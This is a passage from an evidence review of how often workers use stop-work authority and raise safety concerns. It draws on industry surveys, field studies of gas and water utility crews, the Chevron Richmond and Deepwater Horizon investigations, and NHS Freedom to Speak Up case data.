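Safety+Health blurred some of these distinctions when it reported that more than 60% of the workers said they would not speak up or intervene if they saw something unsafe. The survey instead found that workers let about 60% of unsafe acts pass, which could be true even if most workers intervened every week.

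### Why nine in ten say they speak up

Dräger, which makes gas detectors and other safety equipment, published much more favorable figures four years later. According to EHS Today's *Frontline Workers and Safety Managers in the Oil and Gas Industry* (2014), 93.5% of frontline workers and 95.2% of safety managers said they speak up when they see a colleague depart from a safe practice.

The survey had only 129 respondents, and the published percentages are consistent with about 46 frontline workers and 21 managers. If those counts are right, 43 of the 46 workers said they speak up, with a margin of error from roughly 82% to 98%. Even 82% is more than twice the RAD Group's 39%, so the small sample cannot explain the gap.

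The difference in wording can probably explain the gap between the two surveys. Dräger asked about a habit, while the RAD Group asked about numbers of occasions. People can say in good faith "I speak up when I see a colleague cut a corner" even if they fairly often stay silent. In an invented crew of ten, each worker sees three unsafe acts in a week. Six of them intervene once, three intervene twice and one never does. A survey that counted occasions would find 12 interventions in 30, or 40%. If it asked the workers whether they speak up, 90% could truthfully say yes, and if it asked whether they always do, none could.

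When asked what they usually do, workers may also describe the kind of worker they would like to be, or the rule they know they should follow. They are likely to think of serious cases, in which they probably would speak up, and forget the trivial ones. Asking for numbers at least makes them think about last week, although they have to guess at the answer.

Another Dräger result suggests that the 93.5% figure is too high. OSHA recommends testing gas detectors before each day's use, but more than half of the frontline workers said they did not do so. Such common lapses would probably not have persisted if nearly everyone had challenged them each time. Perhaps few people noticed the skipped tests, or few regarded them as a departure from safe practice.

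The RAD Group's own survey contains a similar mismatch. Respondents overwhelmingly said they would welcome a colleague stepping in if they were working unsafely, yet they reported many defensive and angry reactions from others. The RAD Group blames the way people intervene, and tactlessness surely doesn't help, but respondents were saying how they would react themselves and reporting how others actually had.

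In a survey by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, Wingate, Scott and colleagues (2022) questioned 472 oil and gas workers in three states, in private and away from their supervisors (*Self-reported exposure to hazards and mitigation strategies*). Almost all (97.7%) said their employer had a safety programme or written safety rules, but only 39.8% of those who needed hearing protection said they always wore it. The strict word "always" lowers this figure, because someone who forgot once a month would count among the other 60%. The study is about protective equipment, not stopping jobs, but it shows that workers will admit to breaking safety rules when the question is specific and their supervisors are absent.

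### Surveys that ask about stopping the job

Surveys that mention stopping work directly mostly ask about habits or feelings. In the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Results of the survey on maritime safety*, seafarers gave an average rating above 4 out of 5 to the statement that they stop working when they think continuing could endanger themselves or others. The survey comes from a government body that does not sell training, but an average rating does not show how often they stop work in such situations, and the statement covers only the respondent's own work. Stopping someone else's job is harder, and the article in Safety+Health notes that US workers who halt a colleague's work do not have the same legal protection as those who refuse their own.

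Step Change in Safety, the British energy industry's safety body, surveyed nearly 2,000 workers from 90 energy companies in 2024. Platform Magazine's *White Paper now available following largest ever Process Safety Workforce Survey* (2024) reports that almost everybody was comfortable reporting hazards and stopping the job when needed. The companies belong to the organisation that ran the survey, and its partner, Empirisys, sells data analysis to high-risk firms, so both had reasons to welcome a good result. A larger problem is that workers who have never had cause to stop a job can feel as comfortable about doing so as workers who have stopped several. The phrase "when needed" also leaves respondents to decide when a job should be stopped, which is the hardest judgement.

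Questions of this kind are more useful for following changes over time. Havtil (2026), the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, has given offshore workers much the same core questionnaire every other year since 2001. In 2025, 6,349 people answered, about a quarter of the workforce measured by hours worked. They rated 14 of the 39 statements on health and safety more favourably than workers had in 2023, and one less favourably. Because the questions stayed the same, wording is less likely to explain the improvement, but the survey measures what workers think of their workplace, and what they do may not have improved. Havtil's Australian counterpart, NOPSEMA, warns in *Human Factors* (2020) that scores from such surveys do not reliably predict safety outcomes, particularly major accidents.

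### Fear of reprisal

The RAD Group's material is unclear on whether workers fear punishment. In 2011, Michael Allen and three co-authors wrote that respondents had not blamed supervisors for discouraging them from stopping work. Yet Allen later told Safety+Health that workers in the surveyed firms feared retribution or some other punishment. The survey asked workers only for their usual reason for staying silent, so fear of the boss could be common even if few workers gave it as their answer.

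Better evidence comes from the Canadian province of Alberta, where workers have a legal right to refuse unsafe work. With funding from the provincial government, Barnetson, Foster and Matsunaga-Turnbull (2018), in *Developing Performance Indicators for Alberta's Internal Responsibility System*, used an online poll of 2,000 people who had been in paid work during the previous year. An article on the labour news site Rank and File gives the share who feared negative consequences for each action:

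| Action | Feared negative consequences |
|---|---|
| Asking for health and safety information | 10% |
| Raising a concern with a supervisor | 12% |
| Reporting harassment | 17% |
| Refusing unsafe work | 18% |
| Complaining to the government about unsafe work | 23% |

Workers are more afraid to take actions that are more disruptive for their employer. 50% more workers feared refusing unsafe work than feared mentioning a concern to a supervisor, so a survey about speaking up in general will probably understate the obstacles to stopping a job.

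Most workers in the survey did not expect reprisals. But *Fear Factory*, a peer-reviewed article on the same survey, puts the level of fear at 16% overall and over 40% in the most dangerous workplaces. Workers are therefore most afraid to use the right to refuse where they are most likely to need it. People who had not refused unsafe work also named fear of retaliation as a significant factor. This links fear to actual non-use of the right, although the evidence for the link is only their own explanations.

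Barnetson and colleagues also hoped to find measures of workers' safety rights that the government could use to track performance. They found none, because nothing they measured about how those rights worked in practice was meaningfully related to injury rates. The rights may still prevent injuries. Dangerous workplaces have both more injuries and more occasions to refuse work, so a single poll can't easily separate the effect of the rights from the effect of the danger.

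Australian Unions' *Beneath the surface* (2026) reports the most recent figures on pressure from management. It uses a questionnaire that the unions sent to their offshore oil and gas members in early 2025, partly to support their case in a review of offshore safety law. Of the 501 members who completed it, 25% agreed that management pressured workers not to raise safety issues, compared with 16% in a broader survey of Australian workers in 2023. Some of the gap may come from the difference in method. The offshore respondents chose to take part, and members with a grievance had more reason to do so, whereas the broader survey used quotas to resemble the workforce as a whole.

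The same report's claim that 72% of offshore workers worried that raising safety issues could harm their job security is based on a question about sick leave. The unions had asked injured workers why they did not take time off they needed. The published percentages imply that only about 38 people were in that position, so the 72% represents about 27 workers who were afraid to take sick leave.

American Oil & Gas Reporter's *Survey Highlights Benefits Of Promoting Psychological Safety* (2025) describes a survey by Veriforce, a company with a commercial interest in safety programmes. In it, 40% of respondents named fear of retribution or other negative consequences as a common barrier to psychological safety. But the 212 respondents worked in safety, training, human resources and leadership, so the figure mostly reflects what people in charge of such programmes believe about other employees.

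Two results from the Australian survey are more directly relevant to the value of a written right. Among the offshore workers, 13% disagreed that their workplace had clear health and safety policies and procedures, but 26% disagreed that work followed them.

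## Field studies of workers who stop a job

The surveys asked workers how they usually behave. Two studies that share an author, the safety researcher Andrew Rae, looked at how jobs come to be stopped. In one, gas workers said in group discussions that stopping was sometimes difficult. In the other, a researcher rode along with crews repairing water pipes and saw them stop so often that they hardly thought of it as a decision. Much of the difference seems to come from what happens to a job after the crew leaves it.

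### What gas workers said about stopping

For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held 10 focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They wanted to know what helps and hinders workers who try to use a written stop-work authority.

A breached procedure could lead workers to stop their own job or tell others to stop theirs. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, summarise what held them back as fear of how others would respond, disagreement about how risky the job was, and doubts about the objector's credibility. Experience and job security also affected how likely people were to speak up. David Provan, who co-wrote the 2018 study, said that having to explain a stop to a supervisor or ring a call centre gave workers another reason to carry on. He made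 this point in *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of The Safety of Work podcast with Jop Havinga.

The written authority did help, because workers could cite the policy as their reason for stopping. That is presumably easier than telling a colleague that his judgement is poor. Support from management and the team also helped.

Weber and colleagues concluded that stopping depends on procedural, social and technical circumstances as well as on a worker's willingness, and that written authority to stop therefore needs a supporting "stop work environment". This is sensible, because a policy that lets workers stop doesn't resolve an argument about the risk, supply a missing tool or get the job done, and the last of these is the complaint in the study's title. The groups also described different ways of stopping, including transferring the unsafe work to someone else, which was the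 usual way at the water utility.

The focus groups can't show how often workers stop a job, and Provan acknowledges that his team never observed a stop. Participants are likely to remember dramatic or awkward stops, and might not think to mention a routine one, such as sending a job back because it needed a longer ladder. Colleagues were also listening, which may have made some people bolder in what they said and others more guarded.

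For a master's thesis at Lund University, *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, Greenshields (2017) interviewed six people with experience of various safety-critical industries in Western Canada. He found that formal stoppages became counterproductive because of the bureaucracy that followed and the possibility of a reprimand. People made work safer informally instead, for instance by casually telling a co-worker that he was standing in the line of fire. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is.

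### Three months with the crews of a water utility

Havinga, a researcher at Griffith University in Australia, spent three months at a water utility studying how its safety management system affected frontline work. He became interested in how workers stop jobs when he overheard two fairly new operators. As he recalls on the podcast, they had once felt they should do whatever job they got, but had since learned not to do noisy work at night and not to worry about passing on a big job. He then realised that the crews he had been watching stopped work constantly, and he went back through his notes.

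The crews repair burst mains, leaking pipes, valves and hydrants, mostly on or near roads. The work exposes them to traffic, heavy machinery, water under pressure, sewage and sometimes asbestos. A scheduling and dispatch office sends them from job to job. Some crews are a single operator with plumbing training and a truck full of tools, who mostly finds and fixes small leaks. Others have a second operator who drives an excavator, and these pairs repair bursts on bigger, deeper pipes. Havinga followed six crews, ten operators in all, from the passenger seat. He asked his longer questions on the drives between jobs, and he also interviewed supervisors, managers and safety staff.

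Havinga and colleagues counted a case as a stop-work decision if a crew decided not to finish a job at the assigned time with its usual members, or considered not doing so. The crew didn't have to think the job was dangerous. Postponing the work, calling in help and handing the job to another crew all counted.

Stops were very common by this definition. The single operators handed over at least part of almost half the jobs Havinga saw them receive, including several where they only looked at the site. The pairs passed on a similar share of jobs untouched, but never handed over a job half done. More than half of the days he observed included at least one stopped job.

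The article doesn't give the number of jobs or days behind these shares. If all six crews were of the usual size, four were pairs and only two were single operators, so "almost half" may describe a few shifts worked by two people. Local supervisors also arranged which teams he would visit, and they may have picked good ones. But the operators' conversations make a fluke less likely. Newcomers discussed which jobs to hand over, and experienced operators told stories about finishing jobs they would normally have handed over.

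All the observed stops had a practical explanation. Sometimes another crew had better tools or more people, or the job would have run past the end of the operator's shift. Some repairs would have cut off many customers around dinner time, and one job was in a rail corridor and needed a railway observer. Operators also mentioned stopping because they were tired, because the noise would wake people up or because they couldn't diagnose the fault, although Havinga saw no such case.

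He compared each reason the operators gave with the situation he observed and with what other crews did in similar situations. He also checked whether the crew had made its decision soon after learning the relevant fact.

### Why stopping was easy

The operators saw handing a job back as a step towards finishing it. They asked themselves how best to get the repair done, and quite often decided that somebody else should do it, or that they should do it later. Nobody expected a crew to complete every job. Members of the public report most faults, often vaguely, and dispatchers sometimes sent out the first crew knowing that it would probably only find out what the job required.

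Crews also didn't have to defend their decision to stop, which removed one of the obstacles the gas workers had described. They told the dispatch office what they had found and what the next crew would need, and nobody asked them to prove it because only they had seen the site. Operators knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue and had been listened to and not punished. One operator dismissed "zero harm" as a motto, but added that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things".

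Havinga suspects that the division of labour made it easier for operators to return jobs. Dispatchers, supervisors and operators each had a part in planning the work, so an operator who returned a job was not defying one particular boss. Havinga expects more tension between supervisors and operators where the supervisor hands out jobs in person.

Most important, another crew could usually take over. When none was available and the job was urgent, the crew talked to the dispatch office and carried on. Crews were also less willing to stop when customers had no water or when a leak was flooding the street. Once they had dug a hole, they disliked leaving it, because someone would have to fill it in and dig it out again, or leave it open as a danger to the public.

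Stopping a job also made work for colleagues. Crews at the most remote depot brought this up most often, probably because they were more likely to hear what happened to a job they had returned. Safety+Health reports a similar worry from the RAD Group's research, in which some workers knew that if their department slowed down, another would have to speed up.

These pressures are strongest in an emergency, when the work is also likely to be most dangerous. The fact that a crew easily returned a dripping water meter is therefore weak evidence of what it would do at a burst main with nobody to relieve it.

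### Why checklists led to only one stop

The utility had a checklist for each common hazardous activity. Before starting a job, the lead operator used a tablet to mark whether each safety control on the list was in place. The utility expected the crew to cancel the job or get special permission if it could not meet a requirement.

All but one of the crews said at least one item on the lists they filled in that day was impossible. Some ticked the impossible items anyway, some left them blank and some put a cross, but they then did the work in much the same way. They also disagreed about what the items meant, such as whether a particular tool counted as "machinery" or who counted as an "authorised person", but this made no difference to the work either.

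The operators carried on because they thought no crew could complete the items on the list, given the nature of the task and the standard tools. If they returned the job, the next crew would bring the same equipment and face the same list, and the customer would wait longer for a repair that was no safer.

The daily vehicle checks had similar problems, which crews could not have solved by delaying the day's first job. One operator said a pair would need up to two hours to do all its checks thoroughly. Crews also doubted they had the skill to judge some of the parts they inspected, and the depots had nowhere to wash a dirty excavator.

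Havinga attributes only one stop to a checklist, and it concerned the rail corridor. Before the crew left the yard, one operator remarked to his colleague that a job might be "on the train lines". Havinga drove out with the operator, who confirmed the exact location, then rang the dispatch office and his supervisor to tell them that the job was inside the corridor and needed a rail observer. He didn't open the checklist before or after the calls. Havinga later looked it up and found that it did require an observer.

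If workers stopped the rail job, the dispatch office could arrange an observer, which would make the next attempt safer. The table compares this job with other situations at the utility.

| Situation | What a handover or a delay would change | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| Job inside a rail corridor | An observer would be there | Handed the job back |
| Checklist item that no crew could meet | Nothing | Carried on |
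| Blocked pipe near a house, with older equipment on the truck | Another crew's newer equipment would avoid a risk of damaging pipes | Considered a handover, then changed its plan and carried on |
| Urgent job with no replacement crew | Nothing soon enough | Carried on after talking to the dispatch office |

Crews did not always stop a job when another crew had better equipment. In the case of the blocked pipe, they reduced the risk with the equipment they had.

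A single case can't show how much the checklist contributed to the rail stop. The operator never consulted it, but he may have known the rule because he had filled in that list, or others like it, many times. Provan points instead to the involvement of an outside organisation, which gave the crew a much harder boundary than the utility's internal rules did. The crew may also have stopped because a train is a more obvious danger than most items on a checklist.

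Checklists may work better in aviation, where Provan thinks a failed item on a pre-flight checklist probably does determine whether the aircraft leaves. This is compatible with the water crews' reasoning, since a delay makes the flight safer by giving mechanics time to repair the aircraft or the airline time to use another one.

The crews' reasoning is sound for a single job, but less so for the utility as a whole. If they had returned every job with an impossible item on its list, the utility would soon have had to rewrite the list or buy the missing equipment, and later jobs might have been safer. No single crew had much reason to start, because it would have lost working hours and annoyed its supervisor while other crews got most of the benefit. If an impossible item guards against a real danger, that danger is more serious because every crew faces it. The article doesn't establish how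 many of the impossible items guarded against real dangers.

### Whether frequent stops refute the claim of non-use

The evidence from the water crews does not refute the claim that workers often leave their stop-work rights unused. The figure of "almost half" is a share of the jobs the crews were assigned, not of the problems they noticed, so it can't be compared with the RAD Group's 39%.

The two measures can differ widely. In a hypothetical week, an operator receives 20 jobs and hands back nine. Four of these need an excavator, two would outlast his shift, two would cut off water at dinner time and one is in a rail corridor. He carries on with four of the other jobs despite a safety concern, such as fast traffic close to where he is digging. He has stopped 45% of his jobs, but if the rail corridor job was the only returned one he considered unsafe, he stopped for one of five safety concerns,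 or 20%.

In real cases, practical and safety reasons often overlap. A bigger crew or a better tool often makes a job safer as well as quicker, and an operator who returns a long job at the end of his shift avoids working while exhausted. Havinga says on the podcast that almost all the reasons for stopping were only partly about safety, and that avoiding a dinner-time cut-off was mostly about good service. Much of this stopping was probably good for safety, even though the operators didn't think of it that way.

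The checklists are evidence that these rights went unused. Five of the six crews seem to have known of a requirement they could not meet. The utility's rules called for them to cancel the job or get permission, but they carried on. They told Havinga about the problem openly, so they weren't hiding it from everyone, and a cross on the form is a sort of report. Still, Havinga and colleagues take the impossible items as a sign that crews and management did not discuss every issue. Handovers may have made this worse. When crews returned a job, they told the dispatch office more about what the next crew would need than about what had gone wrong, so the utility could get the pipe mended without learning much about the hazard.

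The study does challenge the assumption that stopping is always rare and difficult. When crews gave reasons for stopping, none cited a policy granting them the authority to do so. Havinga and colleagues infer that people who already stop routinely are unlikely to need such a policy, or the assertiveness training that has made people readier to challenge superiors in exercises. The crews did have a kind of permission, though, because the dispatch office accepted returned jobs every day without asking for a justification. This probably helped them more than a signed card would have.

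The gas workers' view that written authority helped them is consistent with this. A policy is useful to workers who must justify a stop, but nobody at the water utility asked workers for a justification. The two studies share an author, so they are not independent, but they differ enough in method and setting to make this reading plausible.

On the podcast, Havinga says he expects every organisation to have some very difficult stop-work decisions and plenty of easy ones, in proportions that vary by industry. He advises turning difficult decisions into easy ones where possible. For example, a utility worried that crews will carry on after finding asbestos could set up a dedicated asbestos team, so that crews would know the organisation expected them to hand the job over. Havinga and colleagues also suggest that procedures should name an alternative for cases where a crew can't meet a requirement,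 and that training should cover when to pass on a job. These proposals are reasonable, but the study didn't test them. Havinga and colleagues observed crews under one arrangement and had no comparison group.

Handovers are also possible only when the hazard is not immediate. *Emergency Shutdown Authority Negated*, a case report on the hydrogen safety website H2Tools, describes a high-risk facility whose written procedures let the operators on duty start an emergency shutdown without anyone's approval. The operators had received training on this and said they understood it. When a shutdown was necessary, the control room operator did not start one, and an explosion injured people and damaged property. H2Tools lists among the lessons that management had failed to support the operators' authority and that investigations had undermined the shutdown process.

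## Accident investigations and official counts

Official investigators have studied two accidents, both much larger than the hydrogen explosion, in which workers also had written authority to stop work. At Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in 2012, some workers urged shutting down a leaking unit, but nobody formally stopped the job. Nobody stopped the job on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010 either, but there is little sign that anyone thought they should. Official counts cover cases in which someone did speak up, and England's health service has published them since 2017/18.

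### The leak at the Richmond refinery

Chevron's company-wide policy gave "any individual" the responsibility and authority to stop work when an unsafe act or condition could lead to an undesirable event. The worker was to stop the job, notify others, correct the problem and resume. *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) gives the fullest account of how events at the refinery departed from this policy. It is the final report on the accident by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

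At about 3:50 p.m. on 6 August 2012, an operator on a routine round found a puddle under an insulated pipe. The pipe carried light gas oil near the temperature at which it can ignite without a spark, and the operator could see no way to isolate the pipe from the running unit. The operator's supervisor and the shift team leader saw about 40 drips a minute. They judged the leak serious but not bad enough for a shutdown, and called the refinery's fire department.

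Over the next few hours about 40 people gathered at the leak. Two inspectors told them that corrosion was thinning the pipe, but that recent measurements suggested it would last until 2016. The group therefore suspected a local cause, such as rubbing against a support, and decided to keep the unit running while they stripped off the insulation to check. They first tried pulling the insulation off from the ground with a long hooked pole, but stopped because the whole pipe moved and they considered this too dangerous.

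Contractors then built a scaffold, and two firefighters climbed it and started cutting away the metal sheathing. Vapour came out, and soon the oil-soaked insulation caught fire. Hose teams put out the flames and, on instructions from operations staff, knocked off more insulation with jets of water. By then oil was spraying from the pipe. Managers finally decided to shut the unit down, which takes hours, but a cloud of hot vapour engulfed 19 workers and then ignited. *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015) reports that nobody died, but that the fire sent more than 15,000 residents to hospital. The search for the leak had made the leak worse, and the tip of a firefighter's pole matched an apparent puncture in the section of pipe that failed.

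Some of those present later told the Board they had been uncomfortable with the work, and some had recommended a shutdown, but none of them formally invoked stop-work authority. One worker argued that the unit should shut down because nobody could isolate the pipe, but "once I gave my opinion, I walked away" and left the decision to the head operator. Another asked whether they should stop and reconsider, since the leak might be higher up than everyone thought. Operations management on the scene replied, "This is an emergency. We need it done right now." The worker dropped the matter because everybody else seemed to agree and nobody wants to take the blame for stopping such a job alone.

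These two workers told people who could have acted, but those people carried on. Neither worker used the further power to stop the job without asking anyone's permission. Training workers to speak up would have done little for these two, though it might have helped colleagues who felt uneasy and said nothing.

It isn't clear how much that power covered. Any worker could in principle have told the firefighters to come down from the scaffold, but shutting down the whole unit took hours and needed the control room's cooperation. The Board found that workers at Richmond had used the authority successfully against skipped steps in a procedure, bad weather, missing protective equipment and unsafe work at height. It worked less well for leaks and other process problems, where a stop could mean a shutdown. The group at the leak also abandoned one dangerous method, pulling with the pole, when it had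 another way to reach the pipe. Similarly, the water crews stopped easily when someone else could finish the repair.

In April 2010, operators at the same refinery had also expressed serious concerns about running another unit with a leaking jet fuel pipe, but managers kept the unit going for two more days, until the leak became much worse. The Board concluded that staff had come to accept it as normal to run a unit with a hazardous leak.

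### What the Board made of the authority

The Board thought a refinery should not rely on stop-work authority as a safeguard. Workers need it only after everything else has failed, often in the confusion of an emergency, and it depends on one person contradicting a group. The Board preferred criteria set in advance. If a written plan lists the kinds of leak that require a shutdown, a worker only has to show that the leak is on the list, rather than win an argument about risk. Chevron introduced a leak response protocol after the fire.

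The Board had made a similar argument about a 1999 fire that killed four people at the Tosco refinery in Martinez, California. Tosco's managers said that workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The Board replied that good planning prevents more accidents than stop-work authority does. The exchange suggests that after an accident, an employer can use a written right to blame the workers who didn't invoke it.

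Fixed criteria are sensible, but people still have to enforce them. The water crews also had written conditions for starting a job, but went ahead when they thought no crew could meet them. A shutdown rule at a refinery should work better, because shutting down does remove the danger, but managers still have to accept the cost each time.

When Chevron surveyed staff in 2008, 95% of 389 operators and mechanics said they would like to be able to stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, but only 68% said they did so. Even 68% looks too high given what happened at the leak four years later. If just five of the people there had thought the work unsafe, and each had independently had a 68% chance of stopping it, the chance that none would do so was about one in 300. Either the survey respondents had smaller matters in mind, such as a missing harness, or the people at the leak were taking their cue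 from one another. The Board favours the second explanation, which it calls "group think", but both could be true.

By 2010, the share of operators and mechanics who thought that stopping unsafe work could get you in trouble had risen from 7% to 12%. Over the same period, the share of managers and engineers who said they would stop anyone at any time fell from 77% to 64%. The Board called this fall statistically significant too, but the 77% figure comes from only 47 people. An ordinary comparison of the two samples gives about a one in nine chance of a gap at least that large even if nothing had changed.

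Chevron accepted several of the findings but rejected the Board's description of its safety culture. According to Insurance Journal (2015), the company pointed to surveys in which employees and contractors said they felt supported. Those responses are compatible with the Board's evidence, because a worker can feel supported in general and still hesitate to halt a refinery unit in front of colleagues.

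Workers gave the interviews after the fire, when everyone knew that a shutdown would have been right, so some may have remembered their objections as firmer than they were.

### The Deepwater Horizon

In 2011, a panel of investigators at the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, then the federal offshore regulator, published *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout*. It describes speak-up or stop-work policies at three companies with staff on the rig. Transocean, which owned the rig, gave each employee "the obligation to interrupt an operation" to prevent an incident. BP, which was in charge of the well, made everyone responsible for their own safety and that of the people around them, and a BP witness testified that any employee could stop the job over a hazard. Halliburton, the cementing contractor, gave all its employees cards for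 recording hazards. Every witness who testified knew about the authority to stop work, but nobody used it on the day of the blowout.

The crew had finished drilling and was securing the well before the rig moved on. To check that the cement at the bottom would hold back oil and gas, they had to run a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure in the well to see whether anything flows in. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and the regulator didn't require one. Two BP employees, John Guide and Brian Morel, had settled on a simplified version by email two days before. A BP supervisor on the rig later suggested that the two men were perhaps trying to save time.

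At least one person on the rig did speak up about the plans. Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's offshore installation manager, testified that the first plan he saw did not include a negative test, and that he told BP's supervisor it was his policy to do one. Leo Lindner, a drilling fluids specialist, ended his written instructions for the day with "If you are not sure, stop and ask."

The test showed different pressures in the drill pipe and the kill line, a second pipe into the same well. This difference should have worried the crew. They discussed it, ran another test on the kill line and put it down to a "bladder effect", a theory that later proved unfounded. At about 7:45 p.m., after watching the kill line for 30 minutes and seeing no flow, they concluded that the test had succeeded, but the cement had failed. By the time they realised that oil and gas were entering the well, at 9:42 p.m., it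 was too late to control it, and eleven men died.

The panel named the crew's failure to stop work after multiple hazards and warnings as a contributing cause. In the same paragraph, it said it had found no evidence that crew members were aware of the multiple anomalies of those two days. These findings are hard to reconcile if "aware" means having seen the readings, since the crew saw the pressure difference and talked about it. They fit together better if it means having recognised a danger. The crew noticed the odd reading but didn't judge it a reason to stop. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) also found evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes, during the crew's pressure monitoring.

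This makes the Deepwater Horizon a poor example of workers knowingly holding back a concern. The crew believed the test had gone well, so clearer instructions might have helped them, but a better promise of no reprisal would not have. BP staff thought 30 minutes without flow was enough for a successful test, and nobody had told the crew to investigate a difference in pressure. A Lloyd's Register audit the month before had found strong mutual trust on the rig and a largely fair safety culture, but warned that Transocean's crews "don't always know what they don't know".

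Inexperienced workers can also judge what is normal by how those around them act. Michael Fry, a Transocean superintendent at the time of the blowout, gave an example at a workshop described in the National Academies' *The Roles of Different Stakeholders* (2018). When an incident occurred on his first day offshore, he did nothing because everybody else was standing around and he assumed this was normal.

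Somebody on the rig may still have had private doubts and kept quiet. The panel could not interview the 11 men who died.

The Macondo blowout led to the federal rule that offshore operators must have a stop-work programme. In its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged that the new rules did too little to protect workers from retaliation. The Board also recommended that workers elect safety representatives with the right to issue an enforceable stop-work order. This would have spared a lone worker from defying a group. *CSB withdraws Deepwater Horizon worker participation recommendations* (Barab, 2017) reported that the Board withdrew the recommendation in November 2017 by three votes to one. The Board still called stop-work authority vital, but decided that it had probably addressed the recommendation to the wrong body (U.S. Chemical Safety Board,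 2017).

### Why accidents exaggerate non-use

Investigators arrive after something has gone wrong, so they rarely examine cases where stopping work prevented an accident. Suppose a refinery has 100 leaks that should each lead to a shutdown. In 80 cases, workers insist on a shutdown and get it. In the other 20, the unit keeps running, and two of those leaks end in a fire. Investigators who study the two fires will find that nobody stopped the work in either case. Anyone who generalised from their reports would conclude that workers never used their right to stop work, although they used it in 80% of cases.

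Some costly stops do happen. At the same workshop, David Walker of Halliburton said that he had worked with four organisations that celebrate stops costing them millions of dollars. He described these companies as unusually mature, and said that middle managers often leave workers feeling that they should keep quiet. Like the accident reports, his remarks don't show how often workers stop work, but they describe stops that those reports leave out.

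Knowing the outcome also makes a warning sign look clearer than it did at the time. The pressure difference is an obvious warning to anyone who knows that the well blew out, but that evening it was one puzzling reading with an explanation that the crew found believable. The drips at Richmond also look more alarming in hindsight, because the inspectors' measurements had given the group reason to think, mistakenly, that the pipe was sound.

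However, one well-documented case can be enough to show how stop-work rights can go unused. Richmond is good evidence that a job can continue even when workers know their written authority to stop it, recognise a danger and tell managers about it. Two accidents provide almost no evidence of how often this happens.

### Concerns brought to Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

The English figures cover people who did use a formal channel. Guardians, the designated people to whom NHS workers can take concerns, received 37,770 cases in the year to March 2026, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026). That was 1% fewer than the year before, after a more than fivefold rise since 2017/18.

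| Year | Cases | Involving patient safety or quality | Involving perceived detriment | Would speak up again, among those who gave feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 32.0% | 5.1% | |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 23.0% | 3.4% | 85.3% |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 18.8% | 4.2% | 85.3% |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | 18.7% | 4.0% | 79.8% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 17.8% | 2.9% | 79.6% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 17.5% | 2.9% | 75.9% |

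Staff may have become more willing to speak up, but guardians also became easier to find. By 2025 there were more than 1,300 of them, and hospital trusts were appointing more full-time ones (National Guardian's Office, 2025). Cases from organisations other than NHS trusts rose from 167 in 2019/20 to 4,161 in 2025/26. A rise in cases could also mean that staff had more to complain about, or that they had lost faith in their managers and gone to the guardian instead.

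In 2025/26, 41% of these cases involved inappropriate attitudes or behaviour, 41% involved the safety or wellbeing of workers, and 17.5% involved patient safety or quality. One case can fall under several headings. The number of patient safety cases nearly tripled over the whole period, from 2,266 to 6,618, but their share fell because other types of case grew faster. Some of the shifts between headings are probably due to labelling, since the share of bullying and harassment cases dropped from 32% to 22% in 2022/23, the first year with separate figures for inappropriate behaviour.

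England's NHS employs well over a million people, so guardians receive fewer than four cases a year for every hundred workers. Workers who don't go to a guardian may still have spoken up elsewhere. Staff in the Swiss rehabilitation clinics reported raising about three concerns each in four weeks, presumably nearly all of them with colleagues or managers. If NHS workers raised concerns only a tenth as often, guardians would receive no more than about one in a hundred of those concerns. The count therefore measures the use of one route, which many people may try only when the ordinary ones have failed, and it excludes concerns that nobody raised.

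Counts of work refusals in Canada have the same gap. An official tally under the federal Code would also tend to miss the most successful refusals, in which the employer agreed and fixed the hazard before any official got involved.

The figures on reprisals also leave out workers who stayed silent because they expected to suffer for speaking up. In 2025/26, 1,104 guardian cases (2.9%) involved perceived detriment, meaning that the worker felt they had suffered for speaking up. One case in eight was anonymous, which suggests that a fair number of those who did come forward were also worried.

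The answers to "Would you speak up again?" have a similar bias, since only people who had already spoken up could give them. The 10,387 people who answered in 2025/26 correspond to about 28% of that year's cases. Even in this group, the share answering yes has fallen by more than nine percentage points since 2019/20. The main change is that 14.3% now say they don't know, up from 6.5%, while the share saying no is about the same as before, at 2.8%. In its findings for 2024/25, the National Guardian's Office (2025) reported declining confidence that organisations will address concerns, which may be part of the reason.

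The annual NHS Staff Survey also asks people who have never approached a guardian whether they feel safe to speak up. In the foreword to the final annual report of the National Guardian's Office (2026), a minister wrote that the survey results show a need for further action on psychological safety. But the question measures how safe people feel, not how often they raise their concerns. Industrial surveys of how comfortable workers are with stopping a job have the same limitation.

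The guardian figures may soon change. In May 2026 the National Guardian's Office (2026) was preparing to close, following the recommendations of the Dash Review, a government-commissioned review of the bodies that oversee patient safety. Its responsibilities are moving to healthcare providers, with some functions going to NHS England and oversight to the Care Quality Commission, the health and care regulator. Unless the new bodies keep the same headings and definition of a case, a rise or fall after the handover will be even harder to interpret.

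## The reasons workers give for staying quiet

Workers who explain why they kept quiet mostly say that a colleague would take offence, that a boss would hold it against them or that a manager never listens. They also mention doubt, time pressure and uncertainty about what a policy covers, but the evidence for some of these reasons is thin. Nearly all the evidence comes from interviews and questionnaires about raising concerns in general, and few respondents were explaining why they had not used a formal right.

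### Fear of reprisal or a damaged relationship

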